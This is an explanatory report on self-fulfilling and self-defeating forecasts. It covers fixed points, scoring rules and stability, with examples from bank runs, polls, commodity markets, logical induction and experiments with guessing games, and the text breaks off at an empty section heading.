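# Where Self-Referential Forecasts Settle, in Human Markets and in Trained AI Predictors

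## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts affect whether they come true. Predicting an eclipse has no effect on the Moon, but if a newspaper gives a bank a 70 per cent chance of collapse, some depositors who read it may withdraw their savings, which makes collapse more likely. Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts performative. Economists and sociologists have argued about them for about a century, often calling them self-fulfilling or self-defeating prophecies.

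*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and traffic gets heavier. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would move the economy away from the forecast. A little algebra shows that his conclusion was too strong. It also shows a harder problem, which is that a forecast of this kind may have several correct values.

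### Bank runs

A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash and cannot repay everybody at once, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first. Published doubts about the bank can create that expectation.

In June 2008 a letter became public in which Senator Charles Schumer questioned the viability of IndyMac, a Californian bank with $32 billion in assets. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion in the next 11 business days, and the bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, closed it on 11 July. The regulator named the run that followed the letter as the immediate cause, but acknowledged that the bank was already in distress (*OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC*, 2008). According to American Banker's *Report on IndyMac Cites Issues at OTS*, a later official report largely cleared the senator and found that the Federal Deposit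 Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits, had seen liquidity problems months before Schumer's letters surfaced. One failure cannot show how many of those depositors would have left without the letter.

Regulators still take the risk seriously. In February 2025 the FDIC stopped publishing the combined assets of the banks on its "Problem Bank List", for the first time since 1990. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said outsiders could now more easily identify a large bank when it joined the list, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2025). Richter's *FDIC Ends Disclosing Total Assets of Banks on "Problem Bank List"* (2025) quotes Hill's concern that the public might identify the bank, or the wrong one, "prompting a disorderly run". Hill also worried that supervisors might avoid downgrading a weak large bank because they feared the consequences, which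 would make the list less accurate. Richter is not persuaded, because the FDIC had published the figure for more than three decades without this harm, and the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank started from losses in the bank's own accounts.

### The reaction function

A forecaster announces a probability p that an event will happen. The reaction function f(p) gives the event's true probability once people have read p. It is flat for an eclipse, since the announcement doesn't change the true probability, but it slopes for a bank run, because the forecast affects whether people withdraw their money.

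A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after it is announced, so that f(p) = p. Any other forecast is wrong by the difference between f(p) and p, however good the information behind it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the fixed point as its standard of honesty. Under this standard, forecasters are honest if they report what they believe, knowing they have reported it.

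Feedback is positive when a higher forecast raises the outcome, as with the bank run and the video clip, and negative when a higher forecast lowers it, as with the traffic. The sign describes only the slope of the outcome against the forecast, so it doesn't determine whether any particular forecast is correct. The everyday phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" is less precise. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an online presentation of the work by Oesterheld and colleagues, pointed out that nobody calls a correct forecast of sunrise a self-fulfilling prophecy. The person who replied proposed keeping the phrase for cases with at least two possible fixed points, where the announcement affects which one comes about.

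### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw, and the true probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Everything after the first p is the gap between the announcement and the outcome. The gap is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so those are the fixed points. For the same bank with the same balance sheet, the newspaper can announce a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run and be right.

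Between these values, the newspaper's forecast is too high or too low, depending on the probability it announces. Announcing 0.5 produces a true probability of 0.476, because too few readers take fright to justify the number. Announcing 0.7 produces 0.718. If the newspaper says ruin is impossible (p = 0), the chance of ruin is still 0.081, and if it says ruin is certain (p = 1), the chance is 0.946.

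Now suppose the newspaper corrects itself. It announces a number, learns the true probability that results, announces that probability instead, and so on. The table shows what happens under this rule from two starting points.

| Round | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
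| 20 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

Two newspapers whose forecasts start 20 percentage points apart end 80 points apart, at 0.1 and 0.9, and both final forecasts are correct. A newspaper that opened at exactly 0.6 would stay there, but corrections move any lower opening forecast to 0.1 and any higher one to 0.9.

### Why the slope matters

The slope of f at a fixed point explains the difference. If p differs from a fixed point by a small amount e, and the slope there is s, then f(p) differs from the fixed point by about s × e. After two rounds the gap is about s² × e, and after three it is about s³ × e. The gap shrinks if s is between −1 and 1, and grows if s is above 1 or below −1.

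In the bank example, the slope is 0.4 at the fixed point 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Each correction removes about 60 per cent of the remaining error near 0.1 but only about 36 per cent near 0.9, so the right-hand column of the table converges more slowly. Near 0.6, each correction makes the error about 22 per cent larger. An announcement of 0.59 yields 0.588, and further corrections move the forecast towards 0.1.

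A fixed point is stable if forecasts return to it after a small disturbance. The points at 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, and the one at 0.6 is unstable.

With negative feedback, successive forecasts alternate between the two sides of the fixed point. If the fixed point is 0.5 and the slope around it is −1.5, an announcement of 0.52 yields 0.47, then 0.545, then about 0.43, and the swings widen. If the slope is −0.5, the same announcement yields 0.49, then 0.505, and the swings die out.

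Stability depends on the adjustment rule. A cautious newspaper might move only halfway from its last number towards the observed probability. The swings just described would then shrink instead of widening, because each error would be a quarter the size of the last, in the opposite direction. In the bank example, 0.6 would remain unstable, because a half step would still move the forecast away from it. A newspaper that knew the whole function f could solve the equation and print 0.6 at once, and the number would hold until something disturbed it.

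### Scoring the forecaster

Forecasters usually answer to a scoring rule, a formula that turns the announced probability and the eventual outcome into a reward. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty for announcing p is

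(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term measures how uncertain the event is and does not depend on p, so the forecaster can reduce only the first term, and does so by announcing p = q. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, underlies the usual training objective of large language models, as Oesterheld and colleagues note.

All this assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. John McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring states this assumption explicitly, in a passage quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). Once readers react to the forecast, q becomes f(p), and the second term of the penalty also changes with the announcement. A forecaster may then gain by steering the event towards near-certainty, even if this makes the forecast less accurate.

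Whether that temptation matters depends on what the forecaster treats as fixed. A forecaster who treats the last observed probability as fixed, and chooses the best report for it under a strictly proper scoring rule, will report that probability. This is the newspaper's correction rule in the table. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a procedure can settle only at a fixed point, and that the starting point can determine which one.

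### When no forecast is correct

Some reaction functions have no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised case from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50 per cent, the authorities impose social distancing, which prevents the outbreak. Otherwise they do nothing and the outbreak happens. So f(p) is 1 for every p up to one half, and 0 for every p above it. Only 0 or 1 could be correct, but a forecast of 0 leads to an outbreak and a forecast of 1 prevents one. A forecaster who keeps correcting the number to match the outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 for ever.

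Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by having the forecaster announce two conditional probabilities. The chance of an outbreak is 0 if the authorities act and 1 if they do not. Both stay true after publication, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the decision to act, and each probability already takes that decision as given. However, the public no longer learns how likely the outbreak is overall.

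A forecaster can also randomise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find randomised forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, and across a chosen collection of statistical tests, even when the reaction function jumps. In the outbreak case, the forecaster could toss a coin between announcing 50 per cent and announcing slightly more. The outbreak would then happen half the time, and a test too coarse to distinguish the two numbers would find no error. This success is limited, because Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every test of this kind that varies smoothly with the announced number and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

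### What the theorems guarantee

The outbreak case depends on the jump at one half. If f is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the single-probability version with a pencil and a square. The horizontal axis shows the forecast, the vertical axis shows the outcome, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal somewhere. The theorem also holds for forecasts over many outcomes. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used this argument in a paper to answer Morgenstern, and Herbert Simon did the same in another.

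Banach's theorem has a stronger assumption and a stronger conclusion. It assumes that the reaction is damped, meaning that any change in the forecast changes the outcome by at most some fixed fraction, below one, of that change. A damped reaction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated correction converges to it from any starting forecast. There cannot be two fixed points, because moving the forecast from one to the other would move the outcome by the full distance, which damping rules out. For example, if f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a forecaster who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.65, 0.525 and about 0.46, approaching 0.4. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same argument for a machine-learning model whose owners keep retraining it on the data it has influenced.

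Banach's theorem does not apply to the bank's depositors, because the slope of f exceeds 1 for every forecast between 0.3 and about 0.77. In this range, a small change in the announced forecast produces a larger change in the size of the run. Brouwer's theorem does apply and guarantees at least one fixed point, but it does not show that there are three or which of them a newspaper will end up printing.

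Finding any fixed point can also be hard. With a single probability, someone who can try out announcements can easily find one by starting with a forecast that is too low and another that is too high, then repeatedly halving the interval between them. With many dimensions, the difficulty rises abruptly. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) measure feedback strength on a scale where retraining converges below 1. They prove that only slightly above 1, finding even an approximate fixed point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of mutually best strategies, in an arbitrary game. Nobody knows an efficient method for that. This is a worst-case result, and particular problems may be much easier, but it weakens any argument that people or machines must arrive at a fixed point merely because one exists.

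For a single probability, the main difficulty is choosing among several self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, writes that the "trouble is not existence but multiplicity" and gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the announced probability is 0.1, her chance of success becomes 0.1. The same holds for 0.9 and for 0.8, though 0.8 is unstable. Her question doesn't determine which of the three she should be told.

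There are several rival accounts of where forecasts end up in practice. One is that people who understand the situation work out a consistent answer and settle on it. A second, drawn largely from guessing games, is that people reason only a step or two ahead, so that a newspaper opening at 0.5 might get no further than 0.476 or 0.446. A third is that the result depends mainly on the direction of feedback, with forecasts converging on the fixed point when feedback is negative and drifting or overshooting when it is positive. A fourth is that history and shared signals determine whether forecasts settle at 0.1 or 0.9, through such things as the memory of an earlier run or a public announcement with no bearing on the bank's health. The last is that trained predictors will favour whichever answer scores best once their own influence is counted (the "performatively optimal" one), whether or not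 it is a fixed point.

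## The view that forecasts settle on the consistent answer

On one view, forecasts settle at a fixed point because someone has a reason to correct any other forecast. The people involved understand their situation, lose money or standing when they are wrong, and can work out how others will react. Economists developed this argument over several decades, beginning with a reply to the claim that public forecasts about society must fail.

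### Morgenstern and Merton

Morgenstern illustrated his 1928 argument with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait for him at Dover, so he gets off at a station on the way. Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had foreseen this, and Holmes had foreseen that Moriarty would. If Holmes learns of a prediction of where he will get off, he has a reason to get off somewhere else. Morgenstern thought businesses would respond to an authoritative economic forecast in the same way.

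The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in 1948, in the essay that made the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" famous. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They withdraw their money and the bank fails. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts out false, and the behaviour it provokes makes it true. He also thought institutions could prevent such failures, and pointed to deposit insurance, which removes most of depositors' reason to withdraw. In this report's terms, deposit insurance flattens the reaction function.

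Neither example involves a forecaster who accounts for the forecast's own effect. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether such a forecaster could be right, and Simon separately asked the same question.

### Simon's election forecast

Simon considered a pollster who knows how people intend to vote and must decide what to publish. Some voters may switch to the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) and others to the expected loser (an underdog effect). Suppose 52 per cent intend to vote for a candidate, but she loses half a point for every point the published forecast puts her above 50. If the pollster publishes 52, the candidate gets 51 and the forecast is wrong, but a forecast of 51.3 would come true. With a bandwagon effect of the same size, the pollster would have to publish 54 to be right.

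These numbers are illustrative. Simon's proof requires only that the vote change continuously with the forecast, so that Brouwer's theorem applies. Votes come in whole numbers, so the real curve has small steps, but these hardly matter in a large electorate.

A stronger bandwagon effect can make more than one forecast correct. Suppose 52 percent of voters initially prefer a candidate, and each point the forecast is above or below 50 moves the candidate's vote two points in the same direction, up to a maximum of ten. The pollster can then publish 62, 48 or 42 percent, and any of the three will be correct. The candidate wins under the first forecast and loses under the other two, despite starting with majority support.

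Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, applied the same argument to the price of a commodity whose suppliers react to a published price forecast. They concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction lie in private prediction, where nobody else sees the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the public forecaster needs to know much more than this suggests, including how many people will believe the forecast.

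Which forecast comes true depends on how many people believe it. For example, farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Suppose the price is 90 − 0.5p when all of them expect a price p. The fixed point is then 60. If only half of them believe the published forecast and the rest expect last year's price of 80, a forecast of 60 produces a price of 55, and the forecast that comes true is 56. A forecaster who misjudges how many farmers will believe the forecast will therefore be wrong even with a perfect model of the market.

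Uncertainty adds a further problem. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a model of a whole economy to study public predictions that must be statistically correct. He found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

### Rational expectations

The 1954 papers show that a correct forecast can exist. In 1961 the economist John Muth went further and proposed that people's expectations are, on average, already correct. Under his hypothesis of rational expectations, the average expectation of firms equals the prediction of the relevant economic theory, given the information available. Individual firms may still disagree and make mistakes.

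In the farming example, farmers with rational expectations expect a price of 60 on average, even if no one publishes a forecast. The price is 60 unless something unforeseen, such as bad weather, changes it.

Muth defended this by arguing that other people can profit from forecasting mistakes. If economic theory predicted prices much better than firms did, someone who knew the theory could make money by storing the crop, running a firm or selling forecasts. These activities would bring expectations closer to the theory's prediction. However, the argument only describes a tendency. It doesn't establish how long the correction takes or whether expectations always settle at the same point.

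### Reasoning to the price before trading

The economist Roger Guesnerie asked in the early 1990s whether people could work out the equilibrium without any experience of the market. He called this kind of reasoning "eductive". It assumes that everyone is rational and knows how the market works, that everyone knows this about everyone else, and so on without limit.

In the farming example, the price would be only 90 even if every farmer expected a price of zero and planted as little as possible. No farmer who knows this expects more than 90, which limits planting and keeps the price from falling below 45. Farmers who know that expect at least 45, so the price cannot rise above 67.5, which in turn means that it cannot fall below 56.25. Each step halves the range of possible prices, eventually leaving only 60, and the farmers can do all of this reasoning before they plant.

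The argument fails if farmers respond more strongly to the expected price. Suppose the price is 150 − 1.5p, where p is the expected price, or zero if that is negative. The fixed point is still 60. If everyone expected a price of zero, the price would be 150, and if everyone expected 150, the harvest would be so large that the price would fall to zero. The reasoning therefore can't exclude any price from 0 to 150. A farmer who knows that 60 is the only consistent price still has no proof that the others will expect it. Guesnerie's condition for the argument to succeed in this market is that supply responds less strongly to price than demand does, which makes the slope of the reaction function less than 1 in absolute value.

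In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, eductive reasoning narrows the range of possible forecasts but does not single one out. Whatever readers expect, the chance of a run lies between about 0.081 and 0.946. Once they all know this, the range narrows to between 0.093 and 0.926, and repeating the reasoning narrows it to between 0.1 and 0.9, but no further. Readers can therefore reject a forecast of 5 per cent, but they cannot choose between 10 and 90 per cent or rule out the values in between.

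Experimenters have since compared eductive reasoning with learning from past prices. Even in theory, eductive reasoning requires great confidence in other people's reasoning, because the argument stops if even one farmer doubts that the others have followed it.

### The profit in a wrong price

A betting market requires less of its participants. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the bank suffers a run, and depositors treat its price as the forecast. At a price of 50 cents, the true chance of a run is 47.6 per cent, so anyone who sells gains 2.4 cents on average. Selling lowers the price, but the lower price also calms depositors, so the contract is still overpriced. Sellers continue to profit until the price reaches 10 cents. If the price starts above 60 cents, buyers profit instead until it reaches 90.

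Only some traders need to understand this. Those who do will make money at the expense of the rest, and should have more to bet with next time. Gradual trading can also succeed where eductive reasoning fails. Suppose the farmers with the steeper response decide how much to plant by looking at a futures price, at which traders agree to buy or sell the coming harvest. A futures price of 70 would lead to a harvest price of 45, so traders sell. If the futures price falls a little at a time, it can stop at 60 before anyone plants.

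But a large trader can also make money by using the price to influence the outcome. Two theoretical results cover the case where this influence is small and the case where a contract depends only on its own price.

### Markets in which every trader is small

Oesterheld and colleagues model a market as a group of forecasters who each report a probability. The market forecast is the average of these reports, weighted by each forecaster's share of the capital. The outcome depends on the market forecast through f. A strictly proper scoring rule then rewards each forecaster for their own report.

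With the Brier score, the size of the distortion is easy to work out. A trader with weight w reports r, and the true probability that results is q. Raising r slightly has two effects. It changes the trader's own error, and it moves q by w × s, where s is the slope of f at the market forecast. When the trader has balanced the two effects,

r − q = w × s × (r − ½).

The left-hand side is the error in the report. A lone forecaster has a weight of 1 and may have good reason to misreport. A trader with 1 per cent of the capital can affect the outcome only slightly, and the error shrinks in proportion.

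If 100 equal traders bet on the bank, the equation gives equilibria at about 0.097, 0.595 and 0.907, close to the fixed points of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The general theorem bounds the error in the same way for any number of outcomes and many other scoring rules. It implies that the equilibrium forecasts get arbitrarily close to fixed points as the largest trader's share shrinks toward zero.

The result requires every trader to be small. If one trader holds much of the capital, the small traders will still predict the outcome accurately, but the market average may be wrong. The small traders' reports would then be a better guide to the true probability than the market price. The theorem also assumes that every trader knows f, and it concerns a single round of forecasts in equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues do not examine whether an equilibrium always exists or how traders would find one.

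### A bet about its own price

Some contracts have no consistent price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if its own price on a certain day is below 80 cents, and nothing otherwise. It is then worth $1 at a price of 79 cents and nothing at 81 cents. The reaction function has the same shape as in the outbreak example, where every forecast made itself wrong.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues prove in *Logical Induction* (2016) that the price can settle anyway. They study an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that sets a daily price for shares in each of many mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is proved. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficiently computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

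Such a market can include statements about itself. For each day n there is a statement equivalent to "the price of this statement on day n is below p". The day-n price of the day-n statement provably converges to p as n grows. If p is 80 cents, traders buy when the price is clearly lower and sell when it is clearly higher, so the price ends up too close to 80 cents for them to tell which side it will fall on. To any efficient trader, the price looks 80 per cent likely to be just below 80 cents, so 80 cents is a fair price for the statement.

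The proof depends on admitting only traders whose orders change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must therefore do neither at some price in between. In an early draft of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain that no stable price would exist if traders could buy at any price below the threshold and sell at any other. Requiring continuity amounts to assuming that traders can read the price only to a limited precision.

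This result holds in the long run and guarantees nothing about any particular day. Each statement turns out either true or false, so a price of 80 cents is right only in the sense that about 80% of many such statements turn out true. The theorem also covers only bets in which a higher price makes a payout less likely. If a contract paid $1 when its price was *above* 80 cents, a price of zero and a price of one dollar would both be consistent, and the theorem would not determine which one the market settled on. Real markets that resolve on their own price also lack the many tireless traders that the proof relies on.

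### Laboratory markets

The best-known experimental support comes from Plott and Sunder's *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988). They asked whether a market price could reveal something no single trader knew.

The working-paper version, Plott and Sunder (1983), describes 11 markets with 8 or 12 students in each. In every trading period, a security paid a dividend that depended on which of three states, x, y or z, had occurred. If the state was x, half of the traders learned that it was not y and the other half that it was not z. No trader knew the state, but together they had enough information to identify it. They could learn about each other's clues only from their bids and offers.

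In one market, a security paid a dividend of 50, 240 or 490 francs (an experimental currency), all equally likely. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, explain how a trader could work out the true dividend. Suppose it is 50. Traders who know it is not 240 value the security at 270, the average of 50 and 490, and those who know it is not 490 value it at 145. Anyone who knew it was not 50 would pay up to 365. When nobody bids that much, careful traders can infer that nobody has that clue, so the dividend must be 50 and the price should fall to 50.

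Plott and Sunder compared this prediction with two simpler ones. In the "prior information" prediction, traders use only their own clue and pay the average of the dividends it leaves possible. In the "maximin" prediction, they pay no more than the lowest of those dividends.

| True dividend | Rational expectations | Prior information | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 270 | 50 |
| 240 | 240 | 365 | 240 |
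| 490 | 490 | 365 | 240 |

By the end of that market, prices differed from the rational-expectations prediction by an average of 27 francs, compared with 133 for the prior-information prediction and 83 for the maximin prediction. In the two other markets where all traders received the same dividends, the average difference from the rational-expectations prediction was 5 francs or less. Rational expectations also predicted prices well when dividends differed between traders but each state had its own security, which paid out only in that state.

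It did badly when traders received different dividends and had only one security to trade. It predicted prices better than prior information did in only one of eight such markets. Plott and Sunder suspected that traders could not tell what others' bids meant. A high bid might come from someone with a useful clue, or from someone who would receive a large dividend regardless of the clue.

The successes have not replicated well. Corgnet and colleagues preregistered a repeat of the two successful designs, with 144 students and four times as much data. Rational expectations no longer predicted prices better than both competing models, and its errors were larger on average than those of prior information. In one market, a security that should have sold for 230 francs sold for 215 in the original experiment but for 98 in the repeat. Rational expectations did predict the distribution of profits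 better than prior information, but not better than maximin overall.

A later version of their paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020), reports that a new design combining features of the original markets did make prices match rational expectations. Corgnet and colleagues conclude that markets' ability to reach such prices is "fragile".

Even the successful experiments support only part of the view. Traders had to learn from prices, and their learning changed prices, so their beliefs fed back on themselves. But the state was fixed before trading began, so no price could change the dividend. A bank run is a harder case for the view because the price affects the run itself as well as what people believe about it.

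### Learning the reaction function

Most of these arguments assume that somebody knows f. The pollster must know how voters respond to polls, the farmers must know how much the others will plant, and the traders in the small-trader theorem must know how their combined forecast affects the bank.

Perhaps people could instead learn to reach the consistent answer. Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, study players who repeatedly choose their actions using a public prediction from an approximately calibrated algorithm, meaning roughly that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The players' overall play converges to a mixture of Nash equilibria, and the predictions are frequently close to one of them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for a single forecaster over many rounds. If the forecaster's average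 score approaches what reporting the true probabilities would have earned, with the outcomes unchanged, then its average prediction error must go to zero. The forecasts may still move back and forth between fixed points indefinitely.

Neither result selects a particular equilibrium, and experience may not help people find other equilibria. If the contract on the bank trades at 10 cents, runs happen 10 per cent of the time, so nobody can profit by betting against the price. Traders see how depositors behave when the price is about 10 cents, but not how they would behave at 90, so they can't learn from the record that 90 would also have been correct.

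## The view that people stop a few steps of reasoning short

According to a second view, most people follow the eductive argument for only a step or two, so their forecasts do not reach the consistent answer. Much of the evidence comes from a guessing game that Guesnerie used as a classroom demonstration.

### From Keynes's contest to the guessing game

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition. Readers choose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices are closest to the average. To win, a reader must ignore her own taste and predict what the other readers will choose, knowing that they are doing the same. Keynes called this "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", in a passage that *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) quotes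 at length. He believed that some investors took this reasoning more steps further.

Keynes's contest can't show how far anyone has reasoned, because any face is a consistent answer if everybody chooses it. Experimenters therefore use a version, also known as the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. Each guess is a forecast of a number that the guesses determine. If the average guess is p, the target is f(p) = 2p/3.

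In *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"* (1998), Ho, Camerer and Weigelt give the game a practical setting. Developers are choosing sites for resorts along the coast of a long, thin country with several natural attractions at its northern tip. The airport will be built at the average location of all the resorts and attractions, and the resort nearest to it will get extra business. With ten resorts and five attractions, the airport will be two thirds as far from the tip as the average resort. Every developer therefore wants to build somewhat north of the others.

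The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Even if everyone chose 100, the target would be 66.7, so it makes no sense to guess above 66.7. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44.4, and if nobody guesses above 44.4, it can't exceed 29.6. Each step cuts the highest reasonable guess by a third. After ten steps it is below 2, and only 0 is never ruled out.

This should be an easy case for eductive reasoning. The players know the reaction function, it has a single fixed point, and its slope is below 1, as Guesnerie's condition requires.

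### Level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchy

In the level-k model, reasoning starts from a typical guess instead of the highest possible one. Level-0 players pick a number without thinking about the others, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2. A level-3 player guesses 14.8, and the guesses keep falling toward 0 without reaching it at any finite level.

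It is odd to assume that everyone else is exactly one step behind. A level-3 player, for example, believes that nobody guesses at random. Camerer and colleagues replace this assumption with a "cognitive hierarchy", in which each player faces a mixture of all the lower levels. Players know the relative sizes of these groups, but each wrongly believes that nobody else reasons as far as they do. The proportion of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

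f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. Under this formula, the ratio of k-step players to players one step below them is τ/k, so each further step is harder to find company for. Camerer and colleagues report that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many different games.

The table shows what the two models predict for a large group, using that average for the cognitive hierarchy.

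| Steps | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A two-step player in the cognitive hierarchy thinks that 40 per cent of the others guess at random and 60 per cent guess 33.3. Their average would be 40, so she guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. Each further step lowers the guess by less, and even someone who reasons very deeply guesses about 22 rather than 0. In this model, 22 is about two thirds of the whole group's actual average guess.

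### First guesses in the laboratory

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 students, who played four rounds for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. The 67 students who played with the two-thirds target guessed 36.7 on average in the first round, and none chose 0. Guesses clustered around 33 and 22, with few in between, and at most a tenth of the students seemed to have reasoned three steps or more.

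Nagel also ran sessions with a target of half the average. First guesses in those sessions averaged 27.1 and clustered around 25 and 12.5, as expected if people start at 50 and take one or two steps of reasoning. The students were evidently responding to the rules, and some did so very well, since the best guess in the two-thirds sessions was about 25, close to what a level-2 player would choose.

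Ho and colleagues found that people reasoned less in some versions of the game. With groups of seven and a target of 0.7 times the average, the mean guess was 38.9. With a target of 0.9 times the average, it was 49.4, about what random guessing would produce. In another version, people chose numbers from 100 to 200, and the target was 1.3 times the average. Three steps of reasoning lead to the equilibrium, because the target must be at least 130, then at least 169, and then beyond 200, so everyone should choose 200. The mean guess was 150, the middle of the range. Camerer and colleagues, who collected these averages, comment that players had trouble seeing that they should choose very large numbers, though they learned quickly.

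### The newspaper contests

Students with five minutes to think and $13 to win may not try very hard. In 1997 three publications gave their readers a week or more and offered larger prizes, including a pair of business-class tickets from London to New York or Chicago. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues compared the results in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (1999).

| Publication | Entries | Average guess | Winning guess |
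|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times (Britain) | about 1,470 | 18.91 | 13 |
| Expansión (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| Spektrum der Wissenschaft (Germany) | about 2,730 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

The most popular guesses in all three contests were about 33, about 22 and the equilibrium. The equilibrium was 0 in the German contest and 1 in the Spanish one, where guesses started at 1. In the Financial Times contest it could be either, because the newspaper allowed only whole numbers. About 13 per cent of all entries were at the equilibrium. Nagel and colleagues found nobody whose comments described stopping at exactly four steps of reasoning. After two or three steps, people apparently saw where the sequence was heading and went straight to the equilibrium.

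The experimenters had little control over the newspaper contests. The Financial Times illustrated the rules with an example in which 20 won, which may have encouraged low guesses, and some entrants asked friends to submit 100 to push up the average. But the same clusters appeared in three countries, among both business and science readers, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one group of students.

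### Why the equilibrium guess loses

Nobody who chose 0 or 1 won any of these contests. Choosing 0 is best only if nearly everyone else does too. Suppose half the players choose 0 and the others average 35. The target is then 11.7, and a guess of 15 beats 0. Even if nine in ten players choose 0, the target is 2.3, and a guess of 4 is closer than 0.

People may stop early because they can't reason further or because they doubt that others will. Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 entrants to the German contest who had explained the reasoning all the way to 0. Of these, 21 chose a number between 0 and 1, and the other 29 deliberately chose something higher. The average guess among the 50 was 6, well below the winning 14.7. Most had allowed for other people's limited reasoning, but not enough.

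Twenty-one entrants said they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes. Half of them chose numbers between 12 and 17, compared with 14 per cent of all entrants. The winning guess in all three contests fell in that range. One man learned more about the right answer from a trial than he would have from any number of further steps of reasoning. He ran his own contest on the internet with 150 players, where 14.81 won, then submitted 14.2 to the magazine and narrowly lost to 14.7.

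A two-player version of the game shows that doubts about other players can't be the whole explanation. The lower of two guesses is always closer to two thirds of their average, so 0 can't lose, and players don't need to predict their opponent's reasoning. *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel in which about 90 per cent of players still chose a number above 0.

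### Training, time and stakes

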